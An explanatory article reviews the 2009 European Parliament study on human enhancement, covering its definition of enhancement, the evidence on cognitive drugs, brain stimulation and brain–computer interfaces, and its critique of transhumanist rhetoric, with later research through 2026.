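# Human Enhancement: the 2009 European Technology Assessment Group study for the European Parliament

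## What was the study, and what did it count as human enhancement?

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, implants, surgery, genetic techniques and similar means to improve people's performance. At first, bioethicists mostly discussed it in connection with doping, cosmetic surgery and healthy people's use of medicines. It also became a research policy issue in the early 2000s, after the American NBIC initiative promoted better human performance as an aim of publicly funded science. European officials soon adopted the term. In a 2008 code of conduct, the European Commission told nanotechnology researchers to avoid certain kinds of "non-therapeutic enhancement", although EU documents had no agreed definition of enhancement.

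The European Parliament commissions studies of new technologies through a body called Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA). STOA gave this study to the European Technology Assessment Group (ETAG), a consortium of institutes that worked for it under contract. Technology assessment is research into the likely effects of a technology and the options for policy, usually for a parliament. Two ETAG members carried out the study, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, Germany, and the Rathenau Institute in The Hague. Christopher Coenen, Leonhard Hennen and Michael Rader worked at ITAS, and Mirjam Schuijff and Martijntje Smits at the Rathenau Institute. The project team also included Pim Klaassen of the University of Amsterdam and Gregor Wolbring of the University of Calgary. In *Human Enhancement*, Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues (2009) tried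 to close the gap between grand visions of improved humans and what laboratories and clinics could do.

### How the authors worked

The team began by reviewing the scientific literature and the public and academic debate, then held two meetings with outside experts. Six people, mostly ethicists and social scientists, came to Brussels on 18 September 2008 to discuss concepts such as "normal", "disabled" and "therapy". Wolbring, who studies disability, attended as a guest and later became an author. A second group met in The Hague on 17 October to discuss regulation. It included a neurosurgeon, a psychiatrist, a geneticist, a Dutch health ministry official and the sociologist Helmut Dubiel, who had a brain stimulator to treat his Parkinson's disease.

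The interim report, *Human Enhancement* (Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues, November 2008), recorded both meetings and sketched some policy options. About forty people debated the options at a workshop in Parliament on 24 February 2009, and the authors finished the manuscript that May, as document PE 417.483. The opinions in it are the authors' own and, as a disclaimer states, do not necessarily represent Parliament's official position. Later writers have sometimes missed this.

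The experts did not provide a ready-made concept of human enhancement. Some guests at the Brussels meeting thought the term "human enhancement" was too problematic for political use, according to an account in TATuP, a technology assessment journal. In The Hague, the sociologist Stuart Blume objected that all technology is enhancement and predicted that the category would be a red herring for policy-makers. Coenen agreed that a more neutral name would be better and suggested "personality-changing techniques", which did not catch on.

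### The definition and its reasons

Coenen and colleagues define human enhancement as a "modification aimed at improving individual human performance" brought about by "science-based or technology-based interventions in the human body". Most of the words in this definition limit what counts as enhancement.

The word "individual" in the definition excludes improvement of the human species. Talk of improving the species recalls eugenics, and the experts in Brussels agreed that it was unfit as a guiding vision. *Human Enhancement* discusses such ambitions at length elsewhere, but it aims to examine actual interventions first, apart from the ideologies around them.

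The reference to technology and the body excludes education, exercise, memory training, food, the ordinary use of tools and "natural" drugs such as coca leaves, although all of these can improve performance. *Human Enhancement* criticises enthusiasts who use that fact to make radical proposals look familiar. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, for instance, had counted both chewing gum and education as means of cognitive enhancement. If a brain implant differs from coffee only in strength, there is little left to debate, and Coenen and colleagues held that so wide a concept had lost any useful meaning.

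The definition also doesn't mention health or normality. Many bioethicists had defined enhancement as whatever goes beyond restoring or sustaining good health. Coenen and colleagues rejected this for two reasons. First, it sets therapy against enhancement, which obscures the fact that some therapies leave patients better off than they were before they fell ill. Second, it requires a standard of health, which makes it easy to class people born with unusual bodies as defective.

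At the interim stage the authors had gone further and dropped the line between therapy and enhancement altogether. Coenen and colleagues then conceded that this was fairer to disabled people but caused trouble for distributive justice and for setting priorities in a health system, where someone has to decide which treatments come first. The final version therefore brings therapy back as a subdivision. A chart distinguishes six situations:

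| Situation | Classification |
|---|---|
| Treatment of a disease or injury that restores the patient's earlier state | Not an enhancement |
| Treatment of a disease or injury whose effects, intended or not, go beyond the earlier state | Therapeutic enhancement |
| Change or removal of an inborn trait that people regard as a disease or a cause of disease | Therapeutic enhancement |
| Change or removal of an inborn trait that people find undesirable | Non-therapeutic enhancement |
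| Use of a medical method for a purely non-therapeutic improvement | Non-therapeutic enhancement |
| Use of a non-medical method for any improvement | Non-therapeutic enhancement |

### Three cases

A runner who tears a knee ligament, has surgery and then runs exactly as before has not been enhanced, because enhancement is measured against the runner's own earlier state, not against the average knee. If the repaired knee turns out stronger than it was before the injury, the operation counts as a therapeutic enhancement, even if the surgeon didn't intend it.

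A face-lift restores an earlier appearance, but *Human Enhancement* classes it as non-therapeutic enhancement because neither disease nor injury caused the wrinkles. The study adds that treatments to give older people the physical performance of younger ones may one day be considered therapy, so the same treatment can be classified differently over time.

A healthy student who takes modafinil, a drug that doctors prescribe for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, is using a medical method for a non-therapeutic purpose, so this is non-therapeutic enhancement. A prescription would make no difference, since the chart ignores who carries out an intervention. Modafinil would also count as an enhancement technology if it didn't work, because the definition covers modifications *aimed at* improvement, and the study uses the separate labels "effective" and "non-effective" for the result. Caffeine is harder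 to classify. A caffeine tablet looks like a science-based intervention and an espresso looks like food, though the active substance is identical. The boundary here depends on the origin of a substance and the customs around it, not its effect on the brain.

Coenen and colleagues count surgery on a child born with a cleft lip, a gap in the upper lip, as enhancement, though most people would call it treatment. They call it enhancement because it brings the child to typical or nearly typical functioning for the first time, rather than restoring an earlier state. They also want to distinguish the effects of disease and injury from traits a person has from birth, and they insist that the concept of enhancement should not rest on any predefined idea of normality.

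This is at least consistent, and it has some merit. Someone born without arms may be perfectly healthy, and calling prosthetic arms a "repair" would presuppose that this person's body was broken. But an adult whose lip was torn in an accident has much the same need as the child, and might have much the same operation with the same result, yet only the child is "enhanced". A health insurer would have no reason to treat them differently. *Human Enhancement* replies that an insurer may still class an enhancement as a therapy and cover it. The child can then be covered, but the label doesn't help to set priorities, which was the reason for bringing therapy back in.

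The chart still depends on an idea of what is normal. It separates inborn traits that people regard as diseases from inborn traits that they merely dislike, but *Human Enhancement* never says which group a cleft lip belongs to. A surgeon would probably call it a disease, or close to one, which makes the operation a therapeutic enhancement. Someone who sees the lip as a harmless difference would have to class the operation with a cosmetic nose job.

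Growth hormone raises the same difficulty. Blume suggested in The Hague that it would be enhancement for a short child of short parents but therapy if the parents were of average height. The chart classes it as enhancement for both children if both were born to be short, and the rest of the classification depends on whose shortness counts as a disease. Coenen and colleagues admit to a "high degree of arbitrariness" on this point. Although the broad definition needs no norm of health, the chart relies on whatever norm society holds.

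### From repair to improvement

*Human Enhancement* uses an argument from Armin Grunwald, a philosopher and the director of ITAS, to explain why the line between healing and enhancement keeps moving. If engineers build an artificial eye as good as a natural one, the manufacturer will call it "eye 1.0", and the engineers will start on version 2.0 as soon as it works. The new version might only be cheaper or need less servicing, but it might also see in the dark or zoom. Each step builds on the one before, with no clear break between them. Grunwald reasons that healing stops when the patient is well, but technical improvement has no such stopping point unless people impose one for other reasons.

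The chart shows that the same device can fall into different categories depending on who uses it. Eye 1.0 is therapy for a patient who lost an eye in an accident, but a therapeutic enhancement for someone born blind. A version with night vision is a therapeutic enhancement for the accident patient and a non-therapeutic one for a healthy soldier who wants to see in the dark. Makers of medical devices may already have the means to produce enhancements, so a regulator who waits for a distinct "enhancement industry" to appear could wait a long time.

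The argument doesn't establish whether any of this will happen. It starts from an artificial eye that equals the natural one, but *Human Enhancement* reports that most enhancement technologies left their users well below normal function. Version 2.0 may take decades to match the natural eye. Grunwald's "necessarily" is also too strong, even with his proviso about norms, because a healthy person has to accept surgery and someone has to pay for it. The contrast with healing only works if there is a point at which a patient counts as healthy, and the definition tries to avoid that kind of standard.

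The bioethicist George Khushf used the term "second-stage enhancements" for those that may emerge from brain research and neurotechnology, bionics and biotechnology, as distinct from older enhancements based on established surgery, nutrition and medicines. They include directly engineered living things, close unions of human and machine, and medical tools that add capacities no human has had, such as seeing in the dark. Coenen and colleagues added drugs that would alter a person's identity or basic traits, for instance by erasing memories or changing the capacity for empathy. They thought these prospects posed the deepest challenge to ideas of what a human being is, but were socially and economically marginal in 2009. People were already taking pills against tiredness, which are less interesting philosophically.

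### Devices outside the body

The working definition in *Human Enhancement* leaves out devices that are neither implanted in the body nor firmly fixed to it. Read strictly, it could exclude removable artificial legs, wheelchairs and contact lenses. But the authors prefer to see devices in almost constant use as functional parts of the user's body, and they say such devices deserve attention at least where they give abilities that humans lack. They discuss exoskeletons (powered frames that a person wears) and headsets that let a user control a machine. They also devote a section to the genetic testing of embryos before implantation, which is used to select embryos rather than to modify anyone.

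*Human Enhancement* officially defines enhancement narrowly but uses a wider concept in practice, so readers can't tell for certain whether its policy proposals cover an exoskeleton. The wider use can be defended as common sense, since a discussion need not stay within the limits of a definition.

### What later EU projects changed

EPOCH, an EU-funded project on ethics in policy-making that began in November 2010, kept the definition and its three-way division word for word. This lends the definition less support than it might seem to, because ITAS led EPOCH's work on enhancement and Coenen was involved in both the study and EPOCH. The old difficulty with the wording also remained. Coenen and Ferrari explain in *Ethics in Policy-Making* that brain–computer interfaces fell outside the project's class of cognitive enhancers because they read the brain's signals to control a machine and do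 not stimulate the brain. The project studied them anyway, as devices that could improve human performance significantly.

SIENNA, a later EU project on the ethics of new technologies, revised the definition. Jensen, Nagel and colleagues (2018), in *State-of-the-art Review*, credit the original to the European Parliament and make two main changes. They delete "individual", so that improvements in the capabilities of the whole species can count, and they write "in or on the human body", so that wearable devices such as exoskeletons can too. The new wording also covers much more, and Jensen and colleagues grant that daily interaction with a software assistant might qualify in some circumstances. Like the 2009 study, they decline to define enhancement by "normal functioning", partly because a colour-blind person may perform as well as anyone.

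Three years later, *Promoting ethics for human enhancement technologies* (2021), a SIENNA policy brief, restored the norm. It keeps "in or on" and adds that the improvement must go "beyond what is typical or average". This excludes cleft-lip surgery, as most people would wish, and an artificial leg that lets its user walk, but less well than average. The healthy student on modafinil is harder to classify, because the definition, read literally, would not count a weak student as enhanced if the drug lifted them to the class average. The injured runner, if a champion, would count as enhanced, since the surgery aims at a performance far above the average. The 2009 study's comparison with a person's own earlier state handles the student and the runner better.

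*Ethical Guidance for Research with a Potential for Human Enhancement* (Erden and Brey, 2021), written for the ethics review of EU-funded research, uses similar wording: "beyond what might be described as 'normal' functioning". It keeps the terms "therapeutic" and "non-therapeutic" enhancement but changes the meaning of the first. In the 2009 study, a therapeutic enhancement takes patients past their own earlier state or alters an inborn trait that people regard as a disease. For Erden and Brey, it takes unhealthy people past typical health. They list vaccines as a kind of enhancement, whereas the 2009 study classed preventive measures as non-enhancing. They also exclude night goggles as a familiar aid, although goggles are worn on the body and let people see what they otherwise could not.

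Non-specialists may not make these distinctions at all. In SIENNA's *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to human enhancement technologies*, participants often did not seem to see a difference between health treatments and enhancement. The findings are only indicative, but they suggest some caution with opinion polls on the subject, since people who say they approve of "enhancement" may be thinking of a cure.

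## Did drugs, brain stimulation and brain–computer interfaces improve healthy minds?

In 2009, Coenen and colleagues found little evidence that any drug or device made healthy, rested people think better. They compared about ten earlier overviews of the field, some written for governments, parliaments or the American military, and ran no experiments of their own. They still expected drugs to spread furthest, because a pill needs no surgery, its effects wear off, and people are used to taking drugs. Their four case studies covered Ritalin, deep brain stimulation, gene doping in sport and the selection of embryos.

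### What the drugs did in 2009

Amphetamines are the oldest of these drugs, and war pilots and pop musicians had taken them for decades. Coenen and colleagues judged them moderately effective against fatigue. The drugs seemed to improve memory only in people with below-average working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it), and they might even harm people with a good memory. Coenen and colleagues considered amphetamines unattractive as enhancers because of their side effects, above all the risk of addiction.

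Methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin, is a similar but milder stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The study is less consistent about its effects on healthy people. Its survey of the evidence says methylphenidate has fewer enhancing effects than amphetamines, "if any at all". But its case study cites a 1978 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues in which stimulants of this kind improved attention in people without ADHD even more than in people with it.

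According to the case study, psychiatrists came to reason that if a drug restores normal behaviour, the earlier behaviour must have been a disorder. The 1978 result undermines this reasoning, because if the drug sharpens nearly everyone's attention, a good response to it can't show that a child was ill. Doctors had no test to confirm ADHD, and estimates of how many children had it ranged from 0.5% to 26%. It was therefore often unclear whether a child on Ritalin was a patient or a healthy child on an enhancer.

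The 2009 study nearly contradicts itself on modafinil, a narcolepsy drug. It first says that modafinil improves working memory and memory for events, including in healthy young adults. Two sentences later, it reports "no consistent evidence" of any improvement in healthy adults who are not short of sleep. The most likely explanation is that the trials disagreed. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes one such disagreement. Several modafinil trials found no benefit on tests of switching between tasks, while another found a gain and another a loss. The 2009 study's executive summary includes only the more cautious finding.

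For antidepressants, Coenen and colleagues relied on a 2008 review by Repantis and colleagues, who had searched for placebo-controlled trials of eleven antidepressants in healthy people. The review found slightly lower wakefulness and some improvement in memory, but the memory result came from a single trial. It found no clear benefit when people took the drugs repeatedly, for about two weeks on average. Most of the trials were not designed to test for enhancement, so they are weak evidence for or against it.

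The clearest benefits appeared in people who were tired or under stress. Beta-blockers, for example, can help a musician with stage fright to concentrate. In a company-sponsored experiment, sleep-deprived monkeys did 15% to 25% worse on their tasks, and a single dose of an ampakine, an experimental memory drug, removed the deficit. A stimulant may likewise restore some or all of the performance a person has lost by staying awake all night, but a night's sleep would have done the same. Coenen and colleagues thought these states resembled illness more than health, and noted that people often took the drugs to offset the effects of unhealthy habits.

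### What later trials found

Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took a single dose of modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine and then did laboratory tests. Across all the tests, modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, which would move a person from the middle of the placebo group to about the 55th and 58th percentiles, respectively. Methylphenidate's effect was larger on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42) than overall. Modafinil's overall effect was below 0.2, which Roberts and colleagues treated as the smallest effect worth caring about.

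These figures may even be too high, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out more than twenty further papers that lacked usable data, and many of those had reported no effect. Their conclusion that dextroamphetamine "produces no improvements in cognition" is too strong. Their best estimate of its overall effect was 0.21, the same as for methylphenidate. But the dextroamphetamine results varied so much that the true effect could be anywhere from slightly harmful to moderately helpful, so it would be fairer to call it unknown.

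Laboratory tests of attention or recall are also much simpler than most work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task. Forty adults chose items of different weights and values for a virtual knapsack, trying to pack as much value as possible within a weight limit. No easy rule always gives the best answer. Each person attended four sessions, at least a week apart, and each time took one of the same three drugs or a placebo without knowing which.

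The drugs made people try harder but didn't improve their results. People spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem on methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine, and they moved more items in and out of the knapsack. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant. People found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that, but the average value they packed fell slightly. Each move added less value, apparently because they searched less systematically.

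People who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to improve relative to the others. Chance alone would shrink the differences between people from one session to the next, but it would not usually reverse them. The pattern also fits the older finding that amphetamines help people with a weak working memory and may harm those with a good one. The study had only forty participants and needs repeating, but if the result holds, the people most likely to be hired for difficult mental work may gain the least from these drugs.

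Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, tested whether the drug improves exam results, which is what students hope it will do. Seventy-five students had 35 minutes to study four short texts and sat an exam on them the next day. The average grade, out of ten, was 6.6 for those who took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, 7.0 for those who took it before the exam, and 6.4 for those who took only placebos. The differences were not statistically significant.

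The paper's title claims more than this result can support. The gap between 7.0 and 6.4 is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the recall benefit that Roberts and colleagues found. Groups of about 25 are too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

Research on sleep-deprived people has mostly confirmed the view held in 2009. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (2025), modafinil made eleven people who stayed awake through the night more alert and less sleepy, and some consistently benefited more than others. Five of the eleven reported side effects such as headache or nausea, and participants felt sleepier afterwards than they did with a placebo. A 2026 review, *Sleep deprivation*, cites an experiment in which 400 mg of modafinil reduced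 the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake. It also warns that repeated doses may fail during long periods without sleep and may make people overconfident. Coenen and colleagues had also warned that users may overestimate their own performance.

The 2009 study also concluded that some methods without drugs or technology, many of them from research on teaching and learning, worked better than the drugs. It based this partly on a personal communication from a researcher whose comparison was still under way. A 2015 review, *Pills or Push-Ups?*, compared caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with computer training, exercise and sleep. It reached the weaker conclusion that the drugs were no more effective than the alternatives.

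Coenen and colleagues thought it "highly probable" that better and safer cognitive enhancers would arrive in the near future, mainly as a by-product of dementia research. That forecast looks wrong so far. In 2025 researchers were still testing methylphenidate and modafinil, the drugs that dominated the debate in 2009.

### How many people took them

In 2009, newspapers reported that hundreds of thousands or even millions of Germans were doping at work. The reports were based on a survey by the health insurer DAK of about 3,000 employees aged 20 to 50. About 5% had at some time taken drugs without medical need to improve their thinking or mood, equivalent to some two million people nationwide. But fewer than 2% took them regularly, and only half of those did so to think better; the rest wanted relief from anxiety or low mood. DAK's researchers classed between 1% and 1.9% as active users, based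 on how often they took the drugs and where they got them.

An informal poll on the website of the journal *Nature* produced a very different figure. Of the more than 1,400 people from 60 countries who replied, about 20% said they had used drugs for non-medical reasons to improve concentration, focus or memory. Coenen and colleagues add that about half of all respondents took such drugs daily or weekly. That can't be right if only a fifth had ever used them, so they presumably mean half of the users.

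An open poll like this can't show how common drug use is, because the respondents choose themselves. If 5% of a journal's readers have used the drugs, and users are nearly five times as likely as other readers to respond, the poll will report 20%. More replies gathered in the same way would not fix the problem. The bias can also run the other way. *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students*, a systematic review, includes a survey of Canadian medical students whose researchers thought that users might equally well have kept quiet. *Nature*'s poll therefore shows little more than that some scientists took these drugs. Its readers were also not a sample of the working population, so even a perfect survey of them might have produced different results from DAK's.

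Later German surveys are closer to DAK's result. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement*, a review, reports that almost 7% of people in a 2015 follow-up had ever used such drugs. It also gives the original sample as 20,000 people, whereas the 2009 study gives about 3,000. *Associations Between the Big Five Personality Traits and the Non-Medical Use of Prescription Drugs for Cognitive Enhancement*, which drew on a random sample of more than 6,000 employees, put the share who had ever used such drugs at nearly 3%. In the largest survey, from 2025, Sattler and colleagues questioned a representative sample of 22,101 adults, according to *Leistungssteigernde Mittel im Alltag und im Arbeitsleben* (Milin, Ebel and Schäfer, 2026). In the past year, 3.7% had used prescription drugs to perform better without medical need, and 5.5% had done so at some point in their lives.

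Estimates of use depend heavily on what a survey counts. Sattler and colleagues included painkillers, sedatives and antidepressants among the prescription drugs, so the share taking stimulants is at most 3.7% and probably lower. If coffee, energy drinks, supplements and home remedies count too, the figure for the past year rises to almost 70%.

Students report somewhat more use than employees. In Britain, 6.9% of 4,997 students had ever taken one of the main cognitive drugs, according to *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as "study drugs" by UK university students* (2024). *Beyond attention* (2026) cites a global survey in which past-year use rose from 5% in 2015 to 14%. The German samples show no similar rise, and the global increase can't be treated as a trend in the general population without knowing how the survey found its respondents.

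### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation can also alter mood and thought. A surgeon places electrodes in a chosen area of the brain, and a battery-powered unit under the collarbone sends electrical pulses to them. About 40,000 people had such a device in 2009, mostly for Parkinson's disease or other disorders that cause tremor. Parkinson's patients reported improvements of about 50% in basic activities such as walking and balancing. The treatment eased symptoms but didn't cure the disease, and nobody knew exactly how it worked.

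Psychiatric use of brain stimulation was still experimental. In one of the largest studies at the time, Damiaan Denys and Rick Schuurman treated 16 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Six had 80% fewer symptoms afterwards, three had about half as many, and seven improved by only 10% to 20%. These were good results for some very ill people, but they don't show how stimulation would affect healthy people.

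The risks alone would put off most healthy people. Surgery can cause bleeding or infection, and some patients became manic or psychotic. In one group of 140 Parkinson's patients, six (4.3%) killed themselves. In a later study of more than 5,000 patients, 0.45% killed themselves and another 0.90% attempted suicide. The larger study is the better guide, though its suicide rate was still significantly higher than the general population's. There was some evidence that much of the risk came from depression that patients had before surgery.

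The case for using deep brain stimulation as an enhancement rested on unintended effects in patients. Some found their mood improved, and one man's memory reportedly got much better during an experimental treatment for obesity. Coenen and colleagues stated that nobody was using deep brain stimulation to enhance healthy people. They also saw no clear border between research on treatment and research on enhancement, since a method that lifts a depressed patient's mood might one day lift anyone's.

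*Human Enhancement* also considered magnetic stimulation, which sends brief pulses through the scalp and needs no surgery. Healthy people might accept it more readily, but the British Medical Association had doubts because the benefits faded soon after the pulses stopped and were much harder to produce on complex tasks than on very simple ones.

One case mattered for medical ethics regardless of any future enhancement. In 2004 Leentjens and colleagues described a Parkinson's patient whose symptoms improved greatly with brain stimulation, but who also became manic. He began an affair with a married woman and bought several houses and cars with money he didn't have, and he didn't realize anything was wrong while the device was on. When it was switched off, he understood what he had done and regretted it, but his severe Parkinson's symptoms returned, and he chose to have it switched on again.

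Informed consent normally requires that a patient understands what a treatment will do, agrees freely and can later change their mind. Coenen and colleagues point out that this man's illness probably drove his choice. That is not unusual, since people often accept harsh treatments because the alternative is worse, and doctors still regard their consent as valid. The harder problem is that once the current is flowing, he can no longer see the harm that would give him a reason to stop, so his right to withdraw means very little in practice.

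Consent given once, before surgery, doesn't solve this problem. The patient and the doctors might agree in advance, while the device is off, on what counts as a warning sign and who may then turn the stimulation down. The Dutch rules described in the study already required the family's approval as well as the patient's, so relatives could perhaps make that decision. Coenen and colleagues don't propose a solution, but ask whether the idea of consent needs revision and whether the patient, the doctors or the device should answer for the damage, although a device can't repay debts.

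### Brain–computer interfaces

Brain–computer interfaces also had early successes. Monkeys had learned to guide a cursor with signals from their brains, and a man paralysed from the neck down could check his email, play computer games and control a robot arm. Other implants sent signals to the brain. Many deaf people already used cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing system electrically, but artificial retinas gave blind people very little sight. Users of both still heard or saw less well than healthy people.

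The British researcher Kevin Warwick, who was healthy, experimented on himself. With electrodes implanted in a nerve in his arm, he received input from an ultrasonic sensor, controlled a robotic hand over the internet and felt the force on its fingertips. He and his wife also exchanged simple signals between their nervous systems. An artificial hippocampus was a more ambitious proposal. The chip would take over the work of damaged tissue in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on. The project leader spoke of commercial and military uses, but the device was far from clinical use.

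Much of the money came from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research that other agencies would turn down. It paid for work on direct links between brains and computers and on a portable magnetic stimulator to counter fatigue. The Pentagon's scientific advisers warned that an enemy who needed much less sleep would pose a serious threat, but thought such an enemy unlikely for the time being. Military agencies were probably the main public funders of research that openly aimed at enhancement, but they spent far more on related fields such as equipment outside the body and new ways of working with machines.

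Coenen and colleagues concluded that visions of neurotechnology for superhuman performance or abilities untypical of the species had "no real basis" in research and development. This was fair about superhuman performance but too sweeping about new abilities. Warwick's ultrasonic sense, which they had described a few pages earlier, was a new ability, though a crude one. They also called seeing in infrared a reasonably realistic prospect. A self-experiment by one enthusiast gives such visions some basis, though a thin one.

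The implants of 2026 are much closer to ordinary medicine. In March, China's regulator approved NEO, made by Neuracle. Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, describes it as the first invasive brain–computer interface cleared for clinical use. Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, reports that a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July, ten years after a car accident impaired the use of his hand. The system decodes signals from his brain and uses them to drive an external device that helps his hand move.

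In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced in late November that it had permission for a pivotal trial, which is meant to produce the evidence for marketing approval. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible. The company says more than 30 people had taken part in its earlier work. The implant detects brain activity associated with an intended movement, and software turns it into computer commands. One participant with ALS could type this way. The device doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech, and it is still not approved for sale.

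Neither NEO nor Neuralink's device has been shown to make a healthy person think faster, remember more or control a computer better than they can by hand. Moving a cursor without using any muscles could be called a new ability, since healthy people can't do it, but most people can get the same result with a mouse. The implant's value lies in restoring that control to someone who has lost it. Musk's hopes go well beyond medicine, though. In *The Merge*, Vance discusses the cursor control of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, together with Musk's belief in a future where humans and machines become one.

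## How did the study explain transhumanism and the expectation of superhuman machines?

Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human constraints such as ageing, suffering and limited intelligence. Coenen and colleagues had found little evidence that any drug or device made healthy people think better, so they had to explain why respected scientists, officials and investors talked as if a new kind of human being were coming. They concluded that these people were reviving a belief about progress from the 1870s. They explained the expectation of superhuman machines in much the same way.

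### How promoters made their case

Coenen and colleagues identify three rhetorical strategies among keen promoters of enhancement. Some liken new technologies to familiar habits, presenting a brain implant as the next step after coffee, exercise or cosmetic surgery. Some attribute enhancement to an innate human striving that they say also produced tools, medicine, education and religious ecstasy. Others point to real advances in medicine and announce a revolution, or even a break in the history of the species.

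Transhumanist writing often appeals to innate striving. Bostrom (2005) begins *A History of Transhumanist Thought* by claiming that the desire for new capacities is as old as humanity. Coenen and colleagues don't dispute this, but they object, following the bioethicist Erik Parens, that a new means to an old end can make a moral difference. A student who wants a better memory can rehearse her notes or, one day perhaps, have a memory chip implanted, but only the chip has a manufacturer who might be able to change how it works.

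Promoters of human enhancement present it as ordinary when they compare it to coffee and as unprecedented when they predict a revolution. Coenen and colleagues think promoters use the coffee comparison to distract critics from the radical aims, and the predictions to attract attention and make the lesser aims look modest. That may be true of some people, but the two claims are compatible, so a person can sincerely believe both. The steam engine, for example, continued a very old effort to save labour and also transformed society.

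The study comes close to the coffee argument when it uses Grunwald's example of an artificial eye to argue that there is no clear break between repair and improvement. But Grunwald concludes that people have to set limits because the technology won't provide any, while the promoters conclude that there is nothing new to worry about.

### A small movement and its wider network

The World Transhumanist Association had several thousand members in 2009. Its declaration forecasts that technology will radically change humanity, and foresees an end to inevitable ageing, to limits on "human and artificial intellects" and to confinement on Earth. Coenen and colleagues call this deterministic because it presents humanity as being changed rather than making the decisions. They also argue that organised transhumanists were only the most vocal part of a wider network whose members "share, or at least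 tactically endorse" the same worldview.

The study's main evidence is the NBIC initiative. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored its workshops, the first in 2001. The military research agency DARPA, NASA and computer companies took part. Mihail Roco, an engineer who had done much to promote nanotechnology, led the initiative with William Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion and a transhumanist. In their programme, they imagined more durable bodies, direct communication between brains and a "golden age" of peace and prosperity. They suggested that humanity might come to resemble a single distributed brain, possibly regulated with the help of a "predictive science of society". Some participants also hoped to upload parts of a person's mind to computers or robots. Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes, both leaders of the transhumanist association,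 contributed to the initiative's publications.

The initiative had less power than its programme suggests. It never became the large funding scheme its organisers wanted, its political influence peaked in 2003 and 2004, and it seemed inactive after 2006. Military agencies withdrew, and activists and transhumanist scholars largely replaced the respected scientists who had written for its early reports. Coenen and colleagues also explain that the participating institutions had their own aims. DARPA, for example, used its participation to promote its existing projects. The initiative is therefore good evidence that officials found transhumanist ideas useful, but weaker evidence that they believed them.

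The journal *Nature* is a more doubtful case. Its editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, had announced that he no longer opposed enhancement drugs for healthy people, and would accept his own grown-up children taking them for a good purpose if the side effects were tolerable and there was no risk of addiction. He then co-wrote an article in *Nature* with Henry Greely and others. They argued that mentally competent adults should generally be free to use such drugs, asked for evidence on risks and benefits, and said that employers and schools should not generally require anyone to take the drugs. They allowed exceptions for particular occupations where a drug would substantially improve safety, for example if a very safe drug helped surgeons save more patients.

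Coenen and colleagues fairly criticize the article by Greely and his co-authors for wanting a new policy while conceding that the evidence for the drugs was scarce, and for placing drugs and brain chips in the same general category as education and good health habits. But they go too far when they say that *Nature* "obviously also supports" transhumanist visions. They infer this from a public debate the journal held in London in November 2008. The panel consisted of Kevin Warwick, who had experimented with implants in his own body; the ethicist Andy Miah; and Aubrey de Grey, who wanted to extend human life indefinitely.

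The host of a debate doesn't necessarily share the speakers' opinions. Miah was also announced as a speaker at the European Parliament's own workshop on the study in February 2009, which doesn't mean that Parliament endorsed transhumanism. BioEdge's *EU committee to study ethics of cyborgs* reports that he welcomed enhancement in the *Guardian* at about the time Parliament took up the subject.

Coenen and colleagues found more support among technology companies and their investors. Peter Thiel, who had made a fortune from internet services, gave 3.5 million dollars to de Grey's work. He also helped start the annual conferences of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Google and one of his investment companies sponsored. In the summer of 2008, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, told a developers' conference that machine intelligence would eventually exceed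 human intelligence. That December, the inventor Ray Kurzweil presented similar ideas to a US Army science conference.

In February 2009, NASA's Ames Research Center announced that it would house Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded to study the effects of the expected change. The university planned a nine-week course for graduates and shorter ones for executives. NASA Ames soon clarified that its employees were not involved in running the university.

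Thiel spent his own money on the cause and Rattner made the prediction himself, but NASA Ames only provided premises. The phrase "or at least tactically endorse" lets Coenen and colleagues count all these cases. This makes their claim hard to refute, since it covers both people who believed in the vision and people who merely found it useful. Their evidence shows that transhumanists had access to powerful institutions, but not how many people in those institutions shared the transhumanist worldview.

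Coenen later made a stronger claim about the industry in *Transhumanism and its Genesis* (Coenen, 2014), describing transhumanism as a worldview for "significant parts of the technoscientific elite" in the United States and elsewhere.

### Rivals who needed each other

The best-known opponents of enhancement sat on the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had created. Its 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*, cited the NBIC initiative as the kind of thinking that could lead to the cheerful, empty society of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Leon Kass, the council's first chairman, thought that free markets, compassion and moral pluralism could produce such a society without a dictator. Asked to name the world's most dangerous idea, Francis Fukuyama, a former council member, chose transhumanism.

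Coenen and colleagues compare the quarrel between promoters and critics of enhancement to "a show fight between hostile brothers". They argue that both sides gained attention by treating remote technologies as feasible, not that they secretly agreed to do so. A critic who warns that pills will soon abolish human longing, for example, accepts that such pills are coming. This makes the promoter look important and the critic's warning look urgent, so neither has much reason to ask whether the pills would work.

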